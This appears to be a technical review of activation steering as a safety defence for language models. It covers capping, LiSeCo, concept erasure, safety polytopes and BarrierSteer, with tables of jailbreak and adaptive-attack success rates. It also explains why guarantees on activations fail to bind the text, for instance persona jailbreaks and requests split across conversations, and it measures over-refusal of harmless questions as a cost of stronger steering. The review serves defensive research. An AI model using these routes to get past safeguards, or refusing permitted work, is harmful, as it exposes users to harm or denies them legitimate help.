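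Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. But on both Qwen models, the new vectors lowered the attack success rate below that of the unsteered model, so they do more than remove a harmful side effect. The optimisation rewards refusal beyond the original level, and the new vectors appear to act partly as a defence.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the new vectors lowered the success rate of one held-out jailbreak by 19 points when added and by 32 points when subtracted. If the effect were linear, subtracting the vectors would have raised the success rate, so that defence is not simply a push along one direction.

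### Requirements for a sound test

An attack designed for the unsteered model may fail on the steered one only because steering has shifted the activations slightly. A fair test uses adaptive attacks, in which the attacker searches again with the steered model as the target, and allows the same number of attempts against the unsteered model for comparison. Fixed jailbreaks, like those in Goyal and Daumé's test, can show that steering has made a model more vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence that it has made a model more robust.

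Steering methods that work equally well without an attacker can differ greatly in how well they resist adaptive attacks. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares models steered by an instruction in the prompt with a model whose developers built steering into its pretraining. An automated attacker with access only to the replies searched for text that would cancel the steering. Prompt steering kept 19% and 26% of its original effect on two models, while two versions of the built-in method kept 88% and 92%. The tests measured how strongly a chosen concept appeared in the replies, so they do not show how well either approach would prevent harm.

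**Over-refusal.** A test also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints from their optimisation for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered model's, but the false refusal rate rose by 50 points. The harmless test prompts should include some that sound dangerous, because ordinary instructions rarely trigger false refusals.

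Steering can also make replies useless without making the model refuse. Korznikov and colleagues used a judge that counts nonsense as safe. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but it makes steering strong enough to break the model look like a good defence. In their tests on Falcon3-7B, harmful compliance fell at the highest steering strengths because the model produced nonsense.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) warns that steered text can become incoherent while scores on two standard checks, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and perplexity (a measure of how predictable text is), remain normal. Tests should therefore include written answers to ordinary requests. They should also count the correct answers that steering makes wrong. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a fixed set of layers turned up to 249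 correct answers into wrong ones. The paper also reports that a classifier that decides which way to steer chose the wrong direction in 3.4% of test cases, and recommends not steering when the classifier is unsure.

Repeated measurements differ even within one paper. Xiong and colleagues report that plain harmful requests succeeded on unsteered Llama-3-8B 2% of the time in one experiment and 4% in another. With compliance steering, the rates were 38.5% and 36%. Such differences don't matter for an effect of more than 30 percentage points, but they would hide a two-point effect.

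The choice of judge can matter far more. On harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, the same unsteered model refused 25% of the time according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. Compliance steering reduced refusals by 14 percentage points under the first judge and 56 under the second.

Results also vary between studies. In the audit, the self-awareness vector raised Qwen 14B's rate of unsafe replies by 38 points. Li and Kasneci later tested vectors for self-awareness and two other traits on the same model, using a different judge. At the audit's highest strength, the three vectors raised the rate on plain harmful requests by an average of only 5.2 points. If the other two vectors had no effect, the self-awareness vector would have raised it by about 16 points. To tell whether such differences are due to chance, testers need to repeat the whole procedure, including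 extracting the vector from a fresh sample of examples, and report the spread of results as well as the average.

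## Guarantees that hold for activations by construction

Some edits to activations guarantee a property for every prompt, such as a minimum value for a projection. The guarantee follows from the algebra of the edit, so it doesn't need to be tested on sample prompts, and it holds even if an attacker writes the prompt with full knowledge of the edit. Concluding that the model's replies are also safe requires a further assumption linking the activation to the text. In tests of such edits, the share of attacks that still produced a harmful reply ranged from zero to more than half.

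### A floor on the Assistant Axis

A chat model normally replies as a helpful assistant, but users can get it to play other characters, and some of these will help with a crime. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations over the replies in each role. The Assistant Axis, v, is the average activation when the model answers normally minus the average over the roles it fully adopted.

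Their edit, activation capping, replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v

where v has length 1 and τ is a threshold. Despite its name, this edit sets a floor of τ on the projection v·h. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, the activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), and (5, 2) stays as it is. The guarantee is

v·h′ ≥ τ for every activation h

This is a provable claim in which X contains every possible prompt. It assumes only that the edit runs on every token and that the arithmetic is exact. In practice, rounding can leave the projection slightly below τ.

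Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 replies, some normal and some in character, which is close to the average projection of a normal reply. They had to cap several adjacent layers at once to get a useful effect, and settled on 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested the cap with 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character likely to comply and then ask a harmful question. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the question alone. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A 60% cut from rates in that range would leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The floor held on all of those prompts too, so many harmful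 answers came from activations that satisfied the guarantee.

The reduction may also be smaller on new jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the jailbreaks and the ability tests. The jailbreaks also came from an existing dataset, so nobody had designed them to get around the cap.

The method relies on the assumption that a model has to leave its assistant character to do harm. To examine this, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model went on to answer harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness, and the rest depends on other things, such as which character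 the model is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, but this may not hold when a floor is imposed on the projection. Those replies came from unedited activations, in which a high projection occurred together with the other typical features of a normal assistant reply. Capping raises the projection but leaves the other components as the jailbreak set them.

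### Steering and control in LiSeCo

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which pushes activations toward a desired outcome without guaranteeing that they get there, from control, which enforces a stated constraint. By these definitions, activation capping is control, while adding a fixed refusal vector is only steering.

Their method, Linear Semantic Control or LiSeCo, lets a developer state the constraint as a score, such as a probability of at most 0.5 that a text is toxic. A probe at each controlled layer estimates the score from the activation x:

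f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−W·x))

Here W is a vector of weights that the developer fits to scored texts. If f(x) is above the limit p, LiSeCo adds

θ = [(ln(p / (1 − p)) − W·x) / ‖W‖²] W

and otherwise it adds nothing. This is the smallest change that lowers the probe's score to p.

Suppose W = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and p = 0.5. Then W·x = 7, and the probe gives a score of 0.999, well above the limit. Since ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and ‖W‖² = 25, the correction is

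θ = −(7/25)(3, 4) = (−0.84, −1.12)

and the new activation is (0.16, −0.12). Now W·x = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the score is exactly 0.5. The activation has moved a distance of 1.4. Changing only the first component would also have brought the score to 0.5, at (−1.33, 1), but over a distance of 2.33. An activation such as (−1, 0), which has a score of 0.05, stays where it is.

LiSeCo guarantees that f(x + θ) ≤ p for every activation x. It can also enforce a lower limit, or keep the score within a range. Geometrically, it makes the same edit as activation capping, because limiting the score is equivalent to limiting the projection onto W. The two methods differ in where the direction and the limit come from.

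LiSeCo computes the smallest correction at each layer separately. Minimizing the total correction over all layers would require accounting for how each edit affects later layers, and that problem has no closed-form solution. Treating the layers separately may make the edits larger than necessary, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because LiSeCo still enforces the limit at every controlled layer.

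Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the guarantee on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, controlling all layers after the eighth. They set target ranges 0.02 wide at different points between 0 and 1 for toxicity, negative sentiment and language. The probes' scores fell within the target range in every case.

**From the probe's score to the text.** Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove a condition under which the guarantee would carry over to the output. Let R(x) be the text that the rest of the model produces from the activation x, and let a be the function that scores finished text. The condition is

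f(x) = a(R(x)) for every possible activation x

If the condition holds, keeping the probe's score within a range keeps the text's score within the same range. The proof is short because the condition assumes that the probe perfectly predicts what the model will write, which is most of what a developer would want to know. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. Their probes classified about 90% of texts correctly for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment, so the condition fails even on ordinary text.

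If a developer only wants an upper limit, it is enough that the probe never scores a text below its true score. But this must still hold for every activation the edit can produce, and a probe's accuracy on a sample of texts cannot establish that.

In the tests on written text, stricter limits reliably produced fewer toxic or negative replies, though the relationship was not exact and even the strictest limits left some. Switching from English to Spanish worked best, and Cheng and Amo Alonso used this task to test LiSeCo on kinds of text the probes had not seen. The table gives the average probability that a reply was in Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

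| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the probes' training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral did well throughout, even writing code comments in Spanish. Gemma did not, although LiSeCo held its activations to the same limit on code as on ordinary sentences. In every row of the table, the probes' estimate of the probability of English was at most 0.005 at each controlled layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their guarantees as holding on data like the training data, but the formula works for any activation. The failure on unfamiliar text was that the probe's score no longer reliably indicated the language of the reply.

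Gemma often replied in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probes had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so an activation could probably satisfy them by being unlike English in some other way. A probe trained to tell one set of harmful texts from one set of harmless ones could have the same weakness.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Cheng and Amo Alonso noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute, and they recommend it for preventing unwanted content rather than correcting it. This limits its use as a safeguard, because a harmful request usually contains some of the unwanted content.

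### Erasing a concept for linear readers

Concept erasure tries to remove all information about a concept from the activations instead of limiting a score. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for hiding a concept from linear readers, which are probes that compute a weighted sum of an activation's components. The edit is

r(x) = x − S⁺PS(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with the concept, and S⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average.

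After the edit, activations with the concept have the same average as activations without it. A linear probe's average output for a group is its output at the group's average activation, so it gives both groups the same average output. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected error, so even the best linear probe predicts the concept no better than a constant answer.

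A nonlinear classifier may still recover the erased concept. Suppose that, along one direction, half of the harmful prompts have an activation of −1 and half have 1, while every harmless prompt has 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier cannot separate them. But squaring the activation gives 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. Extending the erasure guarantee to the model's behaviour therefore assumes that the rest of the model uses the concept only linearly, although its MLPs are nonlinear.

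The guarantee also concerns averages over a set of examples, whereas those of activation capping and LiSeCo hold for each activation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it is exact on the data used to fit the edit but does not automatically extend to new data. They tested LEACE on the activations of image models and found that an attribute erased from the data as a whole could still be detectable within a subgroup. In chest X-rays, for instance, they could still detect which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. The guarantee may also not hold for prompts chosen by an attacker, because their activations need not match the averages.

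### A safe region with many faces

A limit on one projection divides activation space with a single flat boundary. That may be too simple if threats, privacy violations and hate speech produce unsafe activations in different places. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead learn a region with many flat faces, which they call the Safety Polytope or SaP. A follow-up paper, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), writes the region as

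S = {z : φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K}

Here z = g(h) is a list of features that a small network computes from the activation h. Each pair φₖ and ξₖ defines one face. Training places safe examples inside all the faces and pushes each unsafe example outside at least one. Each example is labelled only as safe or unsafe, but some faces still specialised in particular harms, such as kidnapping or bullying.

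When an activation is outside the region, SaP looks for the closest activation inside it:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to φₖ·g(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k

In a toy region with faces z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1, where the features are the activation's own components, (2, 0.5) would move to (1, 0.5). An exact solution would guarantee that every edited activation is in S. But Chen and colleagues solve the problem only approximately, with a few steps of a numerical method that balances the remaining violation against the size of the change. An edited activation can still be outside S, so SaP has no exact guarantee comparable to LiSeCo's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory. Existing results on how many examples are needed to learn such a region depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

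In the paper's tests, SaP reduced the attack success rate, averaged over nine attack methods, from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. The models' general knowledge barely changed. However, Ministral's replies became incoherent under many of the attacks, so its low rate partly reflects broken output.

The tests also showed that an accurate classifier does not necessarily work well for steering. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified activations more accurately than the polytope on all three models, by 2 to 6 percentage points, but it defended the models less well when Chen and colleagues used it in the same steering procedure. Steering depends on the direction of the boundary as well as on correct labels, and moving an activation toward the safe side of an accurate boundary can still produce one that the rest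 of the model handles badly.

### BarrierSteer and its theorem

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace SaP's flat faces with curved ones and its numerical search with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep a robot or vehicle out of danger. A barrier function b is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller enforces

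rate of change of b ≥ −αb

where α is a positive number. Inside the region, b may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never crosses the boundary. Outside the region, b is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so b has to rise.

An engineer usually knows where the obstacles are. Nobody knows which activations are safe, so Tran and colleagues learn the barriers from labelled examples. They train four small neural networks so that all four are positive on safe activations and at least one is negative on each unsafe activation. They then combine the networks into a single barrier:

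B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁(h)) + … + exp(−κb_K(h)))

B is a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest individual barrier, so if B(h) ≥ 0, every individual barrier is also at least zero. With four barriers and κ = 100, the value used in the main tests, B is at most 0.014 below the smallest barrier.

To apply the barrier condition, Tran and colleagues treat the writing of a reply as movement through activation space, from h₀ at the previous token to h at the current one. The model's own movement is u₀ = h − h₀. If any barrier is negative at h, BarrierSteer replaces u₀ with the closest movement u that satisfies

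∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0

where the gradient ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest. The solution is

u = u₀ + [max(0, −∇B·u₀ − αB) / ‖∇B‖²] ∇B

and the edited activation is h′ = h₀ + u. This has the same form as LiSeCo's correction, except that the direction depends on where the activation is. It took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 for SaP.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that this edit satisfies the barrier condition, and derives two consequences for the edited activation:

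- If B(h) ≥ 0, then B(h′) ≥ e^(−α)B(h), so the activation stays in the learned safe region.
- If B(h) < 0, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size.

The consequences depend on local assumptions. The barriers must be smooth, which is true of the networks that Tran and colleagues chose, and the activation must move at an approximately constant velocity u over a single step.

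The second consequence can be modest, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let B(h) = h, so that the safe region is h ≥ 0, and suppose the activation was −2 at the previous token and is −2 again now, so the model's own movement is zero. With α = 0.1, the condition requires u ≥ 0.2, so the edited activation is −1.8, which is still unsafe. The theorem's bound, −2e^(−0.1), is −1.81. With α = 1, the activation would move to 0, on the boundary of the safe region. Tran and colleagues confirm that one edit need not bring an activation into the safe region.

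BarrierSteer also assumes that activations move in a simple way, which is a substantial assumption for real models. In control theory, the condition applies continuously, so the controller can change direction as the gradient changes. BarrierSteer makes one jump per token using one gradient, so the jump may be inaccurate where the boundary curves. It also measures the barrier and its gradient at the current activation but starts the jump from the previous token's activation, which can be quite different.

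Even if these approximations were perfect, the theorem would apply only to the barriers the networks had learned. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee for text. Such a guarantee would need barriers that matched the safety of the text for every possible prompt and reply, but the training data is finite. They add that an activation can look safe and still lead to unsafe text after later layers process it.

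### The theorem beside the results

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, using nine standard attack methods, and tested them on 80 other behaviours with the same methods. They also ran an adaptive attack that was not used in training. The table compares each model before and after steering.

| Model | Success of standard attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest questions refused | GSM8K maths problems solved |
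| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20% → 21% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 42% → 43% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 28% → 29% | 25% → 13% |

None of the standard attacks worked on Gemma, but the adaptive attack succeeded far more often on Gemma than on the other three models. Llama2 had the highest remaining success rate under the standard attacks and the lowest under the adaptive one. Theorem 1 cannot explain this difference because it applies to both models with the same formula and the same assumptions about smoothness and movement. The more likely cause is how well each set of learned barriers matches what the model does.

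SaP also performed worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own tests. On Ministral-8B with SaP, standard attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% in those earlier tests. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to their stricter test, in which none of the harmful behaviours had appeared in training. SaP made little difference against the adaptive attack, which succeeded between 63% and 76% of the time across the four models.

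In a further experiment, Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed edit. Standard attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit added a fixed vector and 12.5% when it removed a direction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. Blocking these attacks therefore depended on the direction and size of the correction as well as on detecting unsafe activations.

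Developers can also train barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them later. Tran and colleagues did this for 14 categories, such as fraud and hate speech, on Qwen2-1.5B. The model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7% with a single-category barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined. They present this as consistent with Theorem 1, but the result depended heavily on κ. They used κ = 0.01, at which the combined barrier can be as much as 264 below the smallest individual one, so once steering starts, the push can be far larger than any single barrier would require. With κ = 50, which makes the combined barrier follow the smallest one closely, the harmful rate was 7.6%, higher than the single-barrier average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stronger steering, and the experiment did not measure over-refusal.

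### The cost of stronger steering

A larger α strengthens the theorem's conclusion for unsafe activations, because each edit must remove more of the violation. The guaranteed reduction is 1% at α = 0.01, about 10% at α = 0.1 and 63% at α = 1. Tran and colleagues tested seven strengths on each model, and the table gives five of them for Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. The main results match α = 0.01 for Qwen and α = 0.1 for the other three models.

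| α | Qwen: adaptive attack succeeds | Qwen: harmless questions refused | Qwen: MMLU score | Gemma: adaptive attack succeeds | Gemma: harmless questions refused | Gemma: MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% | 66% | 33% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% | 73% | 35% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 53% | 32% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 70% | 44% | 64% | 34% | 72% |
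| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 67% | 34% | 65% |

Stronger steering stopped nearly all adaptive attacks on Qwen, but the model then refused most harmless questions and lost much of its general knowledge. Its score on maths problems had already fallen from 25% to 13% at the weakest setting, so the stronger steering does not explain that drop. SaP and a fixed vector lowered the score by about as much.

Ministral's behaviour changed abruptly when α rose from 0.1 to 0.2. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 20% to 11%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 21% to 68%, and the share of maths problems solved fell from 63% to 10%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between training runs. A developer would have to test the model to find the value of α at which its behaviour changes, since the theorem does not give it.

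Llama2 had the best trade-off. At α = 0.1, it resisted nearly all adaptive attacks with almost no downside, and stronger steering brought no further benefit.

On Gemma, no steering strength clearly reduced the adaptive attack's success rate, which was 70% without steering. The 53% in the main results is the lowest rate among the seven strengths, and it is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 23 points. At the other six strengths, the rate was between 64% and 73%. Removing a fixed direction lowered the rate to 32%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions to 43% and cut the share of maths problems solved from 74% to 50%.

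If the attacks on Gemma had succeeded because the edits were too small, a larger α should have stopped more of them. The attacker may instead have found prompts on which all the barriers stayed positive. BarrierSteer leaves such activations unchanged whatever the value of α, as AlphaSteer does with a harmful request whose activation is a combination of benign ones. Or the edits may have moved activations into the learned safe region, but the model still produced harmful text. Recording how often the barriers became negative during successful attacks would help distinguish these explanations. Fixing the first problem would require barriers that recognise more harmful activations, and fixing the second would require a safe region that excludes more of the activations from which the model can produce harmful text.

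## Why a guarantee about activations is not a guarantee about text

Activation capping keeps a projection above its floor on every token, yet many persona jailbreaks still worked on the capped models. An edit controls the activation only at the layer where it acts. The remaining layers then run, a token is chosen, and the whole model runs again for each further token. Any of these steps can break the link between the property the edit enforces and the meaning of the reply.

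### From an edited activation to a token

Suppose a model has 32 layers and an edit changes the activation at layer 20 to h′. The later layers add their own outputs, so the final activation is

h_final = h′ + c₂₁ + c₂₂ + … + c₃₂

The guarantee covers h′ but not the terms c₂₁ to c₃₂, which also depend on the activations of the other tokens and therefore on the rest of the prompt.

Those terms can depend on information that the edit does not change. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal when the sum of two components of the activation exceeds 5. A plain harmful request gives (4, 4), and a jailbreak lowers this to (0.5, 0.5). A floor of 4 on the first component changes the activation to (4, 0.5). The floor holds, but the sum is only 4.5, so the model answers. LiSeCo's condition excludes such cases only by assuming that the probe predicts the finished text perfectly.

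The model then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Suppose the only candidates for the first token are "Sorry" and "Sure", and an edit increases the lead of "Sorry" from 1 to 2. The probability of "Sure" falls from 27% to 12%. If the model always picks the most probable token, the edit does not change the first token, because "Sorry" was already ahead. If the model samples, it still begins with "Sure" about one time in eight, and the rest of its text depends on that word.

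### Later layers that counteract an edit

A layer in a language model often partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and similar models.

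A causal test scaled one layer's output up or down before passing it to the next layer. The more the output was increased, the more the next layer counteracted the increase. The next layer also cancelled changes almost completely along some directions and amplified them by about half along others, so an edit v could become roughly zero or 1.5v one layer later.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering sometimes needs very large vectors. They did not test this explanation directly, since they scaled the model's own outputs instead of adding steering vectors.

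In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors to Llama 3.1 8B. The projection onto the added vector shrank exponentially over the later layers, and the activations moved back toward their unsteered values. Yet when the researchers steered only the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence it was, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time. Attention had carried information about the steering to other tokens while the added vector faded at its original position. A small projection at a late layer therefore doesn't prove that steering has stopped affecting the output.

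In the same experiments, adding vectors for concepts such as origami at the first layer unintentionally made the model more likely to answer "YES" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

### Basins in activation space

Some perturbations hardly affect later activations. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), these plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

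In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions by gradually rotating an activation and measuring how far the output of the following layers moved. The output moved relatively little near an activation from real text. Between two such activations there was usually a barrier, where a small rotation had a large effect. The paper calls the regions on either side of the barrier basins. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics had no barrier between them.

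In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations of refusals and helpful answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in that basin.

If this picture is right, an edit that stops short of the barrier may have little effect, because later layers pull the activation back. A guaranteed minimum on a projection could then hold at every token without changing the reply. An edit can also overshoot the intended basin. In a test of steering from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues chose a separate strength for each activation to place it in the Chinese basin. On text from a new source, 6.6% of next tokens were not Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The gain is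 modest, and they describe the work as largely exploratory. The evidence on refusal is a few illustrative replies.

Some models may have no steering strength that works. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The post suggests that this may be because larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers.

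The test used simple vectors, three factual questions and five coding problems. Commenters suggested that better vectors or edits at more layers might work. One, using a different method, reported no clear decline with model size in Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that more rigorous tests were needed and that specific false facts may be unusually hard to induce. The result therefore provides little evidence about steering toward refusal, since many models already refuse readily.

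### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so an edit can succeed at first and then lose its effect as the text grows. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token of the reply toward an unrelated topic. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

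In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability fairly well. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. Its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all replies, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features associated with recovery. Setting 26 of them to zero reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar strength did not reduce recovery. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them.

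The off-topic text itself explains much of the restarting. When an unsteered copy of the model was given the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model in the same comparison. A model can therefore restart without detecting the steering.

Text explains less of what follows a restart. McKenzie and colleagues had the steered model continue from different beginnings and scored the relevance of what it wrote:

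| Text before the continuation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text of the same length accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms.

A recovery rate of 3.8% would barely affect an average, but a single recovery disproves the claim that the text follows the edit whenever the edit is active. A user can also raise the rate by adding an instruction to return to the topic, which increased successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward refusal, so we can't tell from their work how often a model would recover from a safety edit and comply.

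### Harmless steps in a harmful answer

Even if an edit controlled every token perfectly, harm would still be hard to define token by token, because it often depends on the whole answer. A program that encrypts a computer's files and deletes the originals may be a backup tool or ransomware, depending on who holds the key. Each line is ordinary code, so a probe could give a low harmfulness score at every token, and the limit on the score would hold even if the program were ransomware. A user can also ask for the parts in separate conversations, none of which contains the finished program.

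Small risks also add up over tokens, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of turning the reply toward harm, a 500-token reply has a 39% chance of turning toward harm at least once.

### Prompting a behaviour that keeps some probability

Two theoretical papers by overlapping teams reach opposite-sounding conclusions about alignment. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that keeps a positive probability. They score text from −1 for bad behaviour to +1 for good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

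P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ become

αP₋(s) : (1 − α)P₊(s)

Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore shifts the model toward P₋. If each sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than β on average, there is a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

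sentences that brings the model's expected score to within ε of the ill-behaved component's worst guaranteed level, γ. With ln(1/α) = 20 and β = 10, which are within the ranges estimated for Llama models, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making P₋ a million times less likely would only increase this to four.

Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for P₋. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, close to the length implied by their fitted values.

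Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the theorem's substantive assumptions are about the parts themselves. P₋ must remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text gets, although a weaker version of this assumption lets the difference shrink slowly. P₋ must also keep behaving badly after every prompt. A persistent malicious persona would meet these assumptions. The theorem would not apply to random slips unrelated to the earlier text, because no prompt would make them more likely.

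Under further assumptions, common safeguards only lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior. A protective system prompt adds a length proportional to its own. In a conversation, the model's own refusals strengthen P₊, so the user has to write more. If the developer samples 100 replies and returns the best-behaved one, the formula adds ln(100)/β to the required length, or about half a sentence in the example. A limit on prompt length could help if it were below the required length.

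Wolf and colleagues restrict these claims to models left unaltered at run time, and mention steering as a possible way to avoid the result. But the algebra does not depend on how the probabilities arise. A model steered by a fixed rule also defines a distribution over text, so the theorem applies to it if that distribution has the required components.

### The trade-off theorem for steering

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give conditions under which a steered model would not have such components. The basic result concerns answers of one token, each either safe or unsafe. It makes two assumptions:

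- **Proportional change.** A steering vector of size r changes the final activation by a distance λr.
- **Separation.** This change raises the logit of every safe token more than that of any unsafe token, by at least Δ per unit of distance.

Steering then multiplies the odds of a safe answer by at least e^(Δλr). If B is the probability of a safe answer minus that of an unsafe one, and B₀ is its value without steering, the proof gives

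B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀)

The theorem in the main text omits the factor of ½, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. The curve rises roughly linearly while B is near zero, then levels off at a value near 1, so a large enough vector makes a safe answer almost certain.

The cost falls on unrelated questions. Here the theorem assumes that steering shifts the logits of the likely answers at random. Some wrong answers gain on the right one and others lose, but because the exponential function curves upward, the gains outweigh the losses on average. If P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer, then with high probability

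P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + a(1 − P₀)(1 + k²r²/2))

where k measures the size of the random shifts and a is a constant between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound. The loss is quadratic in r when r is small, so a weak vector can improve safety before it does much damage.

The table applies both formulas to invented cases, with Δλ = 1, k = 0.5 and a = 0.5. The ceiling starts above the true 80% because the bound is loose.

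| Vector size r | Safe answers to a plain request, at least | Safe answers to a jailbreak, at least | Correct answers to an unrelated question, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 1% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 37% |

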